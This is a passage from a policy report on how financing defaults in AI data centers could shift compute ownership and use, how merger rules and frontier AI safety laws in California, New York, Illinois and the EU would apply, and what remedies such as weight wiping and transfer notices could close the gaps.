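| Everyone else | 4.35 million | 21.7% | Up to 43 |

The last column adds up to the Herfindahl index, the usual measure of market concentration, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones. AI compute scores about 1,300, assuming no company in the "everyone else" row owns more than 2 percent.

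When a company with share *a* buys one with share *b*, the index rises by:

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

If a company with 25 percent of the compute buys a rival with 4 percent, the index rises by 2 × 25 × 4 = 200 points. That is roughly what would happen if Google bought CoreWeave.

Concentration has been rising without any defaults. The five hyperscalers owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. At the end of November 2026, the data still stopped there, so the latest share is nearly a year old in a market that roughly tripled in 2025.

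Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't use a strict legal test of ownership, so it may credit a technology company with compute that outside investors partly own through a joint venture or an SPV. Some of the chips may also be collateral for loans. The figures therefore can't show which owners might lose their chips in a default. They also provide little information about smuggling, through which Epoch AI thinks buyers in mainland China obtained between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025.

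### What merger rules would allow

Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 percent of the market.

If Google bought CoreWeave, the index would rise to about 1,500 and Google's share to just over 29 percent. The purchase would narrowly avoid both presumptions, but by a margin smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates. Officials could still oppose it on other evidence.

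The answer also depends on what counts as the market. If officials looked only at compute for rent at the end of 2025, they would leave out Meta, xAI, Chinese owners and the roughly half of Google's compute that Google uses itself. Assuming Microsoft and Amazon rented out everything they owned, Microsoft would have about 26 percent of this market and CoreWeave about 6 percent. A merger would take Microsoft to 32 percent and add more than 300 points to the concentration index, so officials would presume it harmful. But Microsoft was already the main user of CoreWeave's compute in 2025, so the purchase might not change much about who uses the chips.

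A single cluster is too small to trigger either rule. If the illustrative campus's 100,000 chips are recent Nvidia models, they equal about 250,000 H100s, or 1.25 percent of the total. If Google bought them, concentration would rise by only about 63 points. A hyperscaler could therefore buy one failed campus after another without any single deal triggering either rule, although the guidelines let officials judge a series of acquisitions together.

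A buyer whose deal looks anticompetitive can try the failing-firm defence. It has to show that the seller won't be able to pay its debts in the near future, that the seller has little prospect of reorganizing in Chapter 11, and that there was a good-faith search for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. The defence exists because a merger doesn't remove a competitor from the market if the company would have closed anyway.

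A hyperscaler would struggle to use this defence on the illustrative campus if the healthy neocloud had also bid. The neocloud's $2.5 billion bid is lower than the hyperscaler's $2.8 billion, but officials can treat a lower offer as a reasonable alternative. They might also ask why the fund couldn't hire an operator. Core Scientific's recovery would make it harder to argue that a data center company can't reorganize successfully in Chapter 11.

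The defence is much stronger when credit has frozen and no other neocloud can bid. Merger law is therefore least likely to stop a hyperscaler from buying the chips when they are cheapest. Officials also have less time to review a bankruptcy sale, because the waiting period after a merger filing is 15 days instead of the usual 30, unless they ask for more information.

### Concentration by use

The owner of a chip often doesn't choose what runs on it, so a measure of concentration has to count compute by user as well as by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier labs were using in December 2025.

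| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the time. The rest ran smaller models, recommendation systems and many other things. As a share of all operating compute, use was much less concentrated than ownership.

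Among the five labs alone, the index was about 2,200. This figure is rough, and it would have been about 2,450 if DeepMind was at the top of its range. Merger officials might not treat these labs as a market, but a policymaker concerned with who can train frontier models would probably look at this figure before the one for ownership.

The Memphis lease moved the use of 276,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX to Anthropic. Applied to the December figures, it would raise Anthropic's share of the five companies' compute from 19 to 24 percent and cut SpaceXAI's from 10 to 6 percent. That would add about 125 points to the concentration index based on use and leave the index based on ownership unchanged.

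A lab's failure could have a larger effect. Suppose Anthropic had failed at the end of 2025, and its main suppliers, Google and Amazon, had each taken back half of Anthropic's compute for their own models. DeepMind's share would have risen to 36 percent, and the index would have risen by more than 300 points, to about 2,500. Google wouldn't have bought anything, so officials might have had no merger to review.

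Growth could change these shares faster than defaults. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025. In its simple illustration, if they started at 20 percent and their compute grew a third faster than the world's, their share would reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. A general slowdown in lending could make the use of compute less concentrated, at least for a while, because it would limit the fastest-growing labs first.

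### Who gains in four cases

In late 2026, the most plausible case was that one neocloud would fail while demand was strong. The buyer would then probably be a hyperscaler, SpaceX or a stronger neocloud. Customers with contracts near the market price should keep their compute, so ownership would become more concentrated before use does. Customers with cheap or prepaid contracts may lose out.

A lab's failure does the reverse. The cloud companies already own the chips and get back the right to use them.

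If a hyperscaler cuts its spending, it keeps its own clusters, and the neoclouds and developers that relied on its contracts are in financial trouble. Hyperscalers account for a little over half of Nvidia's data center revenue. If several of them cut spending, more new chips would be left for other buyers, which would push down the price of used ones. Labs that still had money could rent compute cheaply.

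A general credit freeze is the hardest case to predict. Few companies could pay cash, so lenders would take many clusters with credit bids, and owners with other income could then take their time buying from the lenders. In an extreme case, the five hyperscalers might absorb CoreWeave and every other owner outside China except xAI, in proportion to their present size, which would raise the ownership index from about 1,300 to about 2,100. A government rescue or a guarantee from Nvidia would stop the consolidation well before that.

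| Right | One neocloud fails | A lab fails | A hyperscaler cuts back | Credit freezes generally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Hyperscaler, SpaceX or stronger neocloud | No change | Lenders to the neoclouds it leaves | Lenders, then companies with spare cash |
| Lien | The buyer's lenders, if it borrows | No change | Existing lenders, with more influence | Whoever finances the bankruptcies |
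| Operation | The buyer, often with the same engineers | No change | Operators that lenders hire | Failed owners' engineers, paid by lenders |
| Contracted use | Current customers, unless the buyer rejects their contracts | Cloud providers, or Broadcom for the TPUs it guarantees | Labs and smaller customers, at lower prices | Customers that can pay in advance |
| Supply | Landlords and software vendors whose consent the buyer needs | Chip makers that guaranteed the rent | Landlords with spare power | Chip makers that can still offer guarantees |

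## Find which safety duties survive a change of hands

A company that buys a failed neocloud's cluster takes on power bills, leases and perhaps customers, but almost no AI safety duties. The main frontier safety laws apply to companies that train and release models, mostly regardless of who owns the chips. A lab that keeps using the cluster after the sale has the same duties as before, while a new user's duties depend on its size and what it trains.

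This checklist is for a cluster that has just changed hands.

| Check | Who owes it | If the owner changes | If the user changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | The developer that trained the model | No change | The new user needs its own if it trains a large enough model |
| Ownership filings in New York and Illinois | Large developers | A cluster sale doesn't trigger one | A new lease doesn't trigger one |
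| Export licence for chips abroad | The exporter or data center | A non-US parent can lose an exemption | A Chinese customer can make one necessary |
| Limits on who may rent | The operator, by contract or policy | The new owner can drop them | The new user accepts whatever limits remain |
| Voluntary safety pledges | The company that made them | They stay with that company | They leave with the old user |
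| Security of model weights | The lab, with the operator's help | Different people may hold the passwords | The operator should wipe the old user's weights |

### Whom the laws bind

California's SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer". GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines this as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers that meet only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report. They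 must also report serious incidents.

New York and Illinois copied these definitions. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 that July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

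The EU AI Act's threshold for the stricter duties is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations (DLA Piper (2025)). The Act binds the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
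| Training compute | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 for the stricter duties |
| Revenue test for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |

The state laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

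None of the three states sets a level of safety that models must meet. A large developer must follow its own framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A new owner could therefore legally weaken a lab's safety commitments, as long as it did so publicly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that transparency rules suit a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

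Congress could also replace the state laws before a large default tests them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither proposal was law when those articles appeared.

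### A restructured lab, a lender and a new tenant

A lab that reorganizes in Chapter 11 is usually still the company that trained its models, so all four laws continue to apply to it. Federal law requires a bankrupt company to keep following state law, and the automatic stay doesn't stop a state from enforcing its safety rules. But the state may have to wait with other creditors to collect a fine.

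The revenue test is unlikely to release a leading lab. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so it would have to fall by more than 99 percent to drop below $500 million. Even then, Anthropic would count as large until the following year, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue.

A sale of the lab's assets leaves a much bigger gap. Suppose several creditors set up a new company to buy a lab's weights, as the Treasury did to buy General Motors' good assets. The new company has trained nothing, so it could argue that it isn't a frontier developer. If it later fine-tuned the model, the state would have to argue that the old lab's compute counts toward the new company's total, and the wording is ambiguous on this point. The new company also has no revenue from the previous year, and unless one creditor controls it, no affiliate's revenue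 counts either. It might therefore escape the full duties for a year while serving the same model to the same users.

The European rules would probably cover this buyer more easily, because they apply to whoever puts a model on the market as well as whoever developed it. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that only modifies someone else's model becomes a provider when the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that means about 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

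A lender that forecloses on a cluster owes nothing under these laws because it hasn't trained a model. It can still bring a lab under them by taking over the lab. Suppose a small lab has trained a model above the threshold and earns $200 million a year. If one fund manager with $5 billion of revenue takes 60 percent of its shares, the manager becomes an affiliate and its revenue makes the lab large. If five unconnected funds take 20 percent each, perhaps none of them controls the lab, and it stays small. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* reads "affiliates" as potentially including major investors, but the statute's definition depends on control, so a passive minority stake probably wouldn't count.

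A new tenant could cross the compute threshold quickly. The illustrative campus's 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves a third of that rate, the whole campus would reach 10^26 operations in two weeks, and a tenant with a tenth of the chips would need less than five months. If that tenant's revenue were below $500 million, it would owe only the basic duties. It could break them without facing the fines in the New York State Senate's text or in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, because the penalty sections for those duties cover only large developers.

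None of the three state laws covers a tenant that runs an existing open-weight model without retraining it. New York's law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

### What officials would learn about the new owner

New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement of who owns them. A private lab must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or who did in the past five years. It must renew the statement when ownership of a frontier model changes or when the information changes materially.

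These are the closest provisions in the state laws to a change-of-control notice, but they would not cover most transfers that follow a financing default. They cover the sale of a model but not of the cluster it runs on, and they don't require a lab to name its lenders, landlords or cloud providers. A listed company has to name only owners with 50 percent or more, so after its November listing Anthropic would disclose less to New York about its shareholders than a private lab would. Its securities filings would provide some of the missing information.

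The duty to file falls on large developers, and a new company that bought the weights might not count as one. New York's penalty clause is broader, because it refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current filing. The state could try to use that phrase against the buyer, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small amount for a company running a frontier model.

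### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud companies can check who their customers are and refuse the dangerous ones, but US law doesn't generally require them to screen customers for AI risks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models. A year later, President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement, and the proposal doesn't appear to have become a final rule. Sanctions law still forbids dealing with listed people and companies.

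Commerce's November 2026 export rule comes closest to requiring a customer check. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. A data center in Malaysia now has to know where a big customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, because those locations can determine whether the data center needs a licence. Exporters who use the exemption for US-headquartered companies must report those transactions, according to Morrison Foerster.

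A tenant on the illustrative US campus would face no equivalent check on whether it was likely to train something dangerous. Protection there depends on the operator's own policies and contracts. A hyperscaler already has people who vet customers and investigate abuse. An operator that the chip fund has just hired to find paying tenants may lack the staff to do this and have little reason to turn anyone away.

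### Why governments watch compute

The case for supervising AI through its hardware owes much to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of power. An owner can deny someone the use of a chip, whereas nobody can take back a copied file or a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and estimate how much training they allow, and a few companies make all the advanced chips.

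A default makes it harder to tell who controls the campus. Satellite images and electricity records can still show that 200 megawatts are running, but not whether the SPV, a receiver or a fund's hired operator decides who gets access. Excluding a user takes someone with both the authority and the passwords, and during a bankruptcy one company may hold the passwords while a judge decides who has the authority.

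In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) warn that a provider that became too big to fail could weaken the government's power over it. But they also say that a more decentralized market would make it harder for officials to control access to powerful AI and for companies to agree on safety practices.

If the five hyperscalers ended up with more than the 71 percent of AI compute they already own, a regulator could oversee most of the world's AI chips by dealing with five companies. But each company would be harder to punish. White House pressure on Nvidia's board in November, which came with an assurance about possible legal violations, suggests how an administration might treat a company it thinks the economy can't do without. The hyperscalers would also screen customers that compete with them, so they could use safety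 as an excuse to cut off a rival.

Ramzanali proposes that Congress separate the companies that make algorithms from those that own data centers, as the Glass-Steagall law separated commercial and investment banking. That would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also leave data centers with owners that have no other business to support them, a problem neoclouds already have.

A bust could instead spread chips among more users. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 83 million H100-hours on the assumptions above. That costs around $230 million at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, or $115 million if a slump halved the price. More companies could then afford a run that only a few can afford now, and some of them would have no safety staff. Lower prices would also help universities and independent safety researchers, who often can't afford experiments on large models.

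Renting would probably widen access to compute more than ownership would. A buyer or lender would usually keep a cluster whole, so most new users would rent from a few operators. The lack of a duty to check customers is therefore a more serious gap than the lack of a register of used chips.

### What financial trouble does to a lab's safety work

A lab that needs cash may cut its safety staff, since they bring in little direct revenue. Ramzanali predicts that after a crash hyperscalers would cut research and other cost centers and demand more work from the remaining staff. This forecast concerns large companies in general, and no frontier lab has gone through a bankruptcy that could test it.

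Twitter is probably the closest precedent. Elon Musk's 2022 takeover left the company with about $13 billion of debt. In January 2024 Australia's online safety regulator reported that the company's trust and safety staff had fallen by about 30 percent and its safety engineers by about 80 percent. The debt made some cuts likely, but Musk also wanted looser moderation, so it isn't clear how much of the drop the debt caused.

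Labs can also cut safety work when money is plentiful. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, and it dissolved the team less than a year later. Competition was enough to cause this, so it is hard to know how much more safety work labs would cut in financial distress.

The state laws would limit some of these cuts. A large developer that stopped doing the tests its framework promises would face a penalty, and from 2028 Illinois would require an outside auditor to check its compliance. But in New York and Illinois the fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois mainly cover employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents, so a lab that lays off those employees has fewer people left who could use the protections.

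Pressure to release sooner is plausible for the same reason. A lab with six months of cash might skip a month of testing if the new model could help it close a funding round. Its customers could push the other way. Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to buy more cautiously and demand more safety than consumers do. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, so a reckless release could cost it money within weeks. A lab that sells mainly to consumers has less to fear, and one that kept its best model for internal use would face almost no customer pressure.

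Investors have already used money to change a lab's governance. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but it could cut the total to as little as $20 billion if the company didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured that October, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions, including that a safety committee would keep the power to halt a model's release. A lab facing default would find it harder to refuse an investor's terms than OpenAI, which was growing fast and had other willing investors.

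Creditors in Chapter 11 could go further. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its board through a special class of stock that the trust holds. A bankruptcy plan could cancel that class along with the other old shares. The creditors might keep the trust if they thought it helped to attract customers or staff, but they wouldn't have to. If they sold the weights to another company instead, the trust would have power only over the company that no longer held them.

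#### Would a crash slow the race?

Some people who worry about AI risk would welcome a crash because it might slow the race between labs. The argument has some force. Training budgets are an obvious place to save money, because a lab can cancel a training run at short notice even after its suppliers have built the data centers. A credit freeze would also hit the fastest-growing labs first.

After a crash, the chips already running would still be there, and they would be cheaper to use. Google and Meta could keep funding training with their advertising income. Researchers with cheap compute and less pressure to ship products might also find ways to train capable models with fewer operations, so more dangerous models could fall below the legal thresholds. A crash would probably delay the largest future training runs while making runs of today's size easier to afford. Whether that is safer depends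 on whether the main danger comes from the most capable model or from the number of people who can build a fairly capable one. The fiber bust doesn't answer that question, because cheap cable didn't let anyone build a more dangerous network.

### Remedies before a transfer

Wiping model weights is the easiest precaution. Used servers can hold copies of a lab's weights and training checkpoints on their drives, and other machines may hold backups. If the lab encrypted everything and kept the keys, destroying the keys makes the copies useless in moments. Otherwise the operator has to overwrite or physically destroy the drives, which takes longer and requires a list of where the copies are.

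Current law does little to require this. The state frameworks must cover how a large developer secures its unreleased weights, but the duty belongs to the developer, not to the operator or the chip lender. Unauthorized access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A lab could learn that a failed neocloud had sold servers with the lab's model still on them and not have to report it under that definition.

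The lab can ask in its original contract for the machines to be wiped, with proof from an independent technician, and a bankruptcy court can make this a condition of the sale. The timing matters because a buyer that wants to keep the lab as a customer won't want the machines erased, and if the lab is also in bankruptcy, its creditors may need a secure copy of the weights before the operator deletes the rest.

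Lenders and buyers could write broader safety terms into their contracts. A loan agreement could require any replacement operator to meet a security standard and keep screening customers. A lease could limit what Clifford Chance calls "qualified transferees", the parties allowed to take over without new negotiations, to companies that meet that standard. Such terms bind a lender from the day it signs, without a new law. But the parties can usually waive them, and a fund with an empty data hall has a strong reason to waive a rule that excludes a paying tenant, perhaps without officials ever hearing about it.

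Gertz and Kilcrease propose putting basic safety and security conditions into government approvals for AI infrastructure. The lender couldn't waive these conditions if they were part of a permit or power approval that a buyer had to take over with the site. This would work best for new campuses, since adding conditions to existing permits is harder, and it wouldn't cover a buyer that moved the chips elsewhere.

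A law could keep regulators from finding out too late by requiring the seller, lender or operator to notify them before a cluster above a certain size gets a new owner or main user. The law would have to cover foreclosures, which US merger rules exempt, and big leases like the one that moved Colossus 1 from SpaceX to Anthropic without a sale. The notice could name the operator, the largest customers and the person responsible for security.

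A 15-day notice period could delay a transfer, and the illustrative campus's $2.37 billion of equipment would lose about $40 million in value over that time at a 35 percent annual decline. A bankruptcy sale already takes at least 30 days or so, and the notice could run at the same time. But a private foreclosure can finish in as little as 10 days, so the notice could delay it, and the lender should probably be allowed to keep the existing operator and customers in place in the meantime. Notice alone wouldn't let officials stop a bad transfer, and they would have little power to object unless the buyer was foreign or the deal raised competition concerns.
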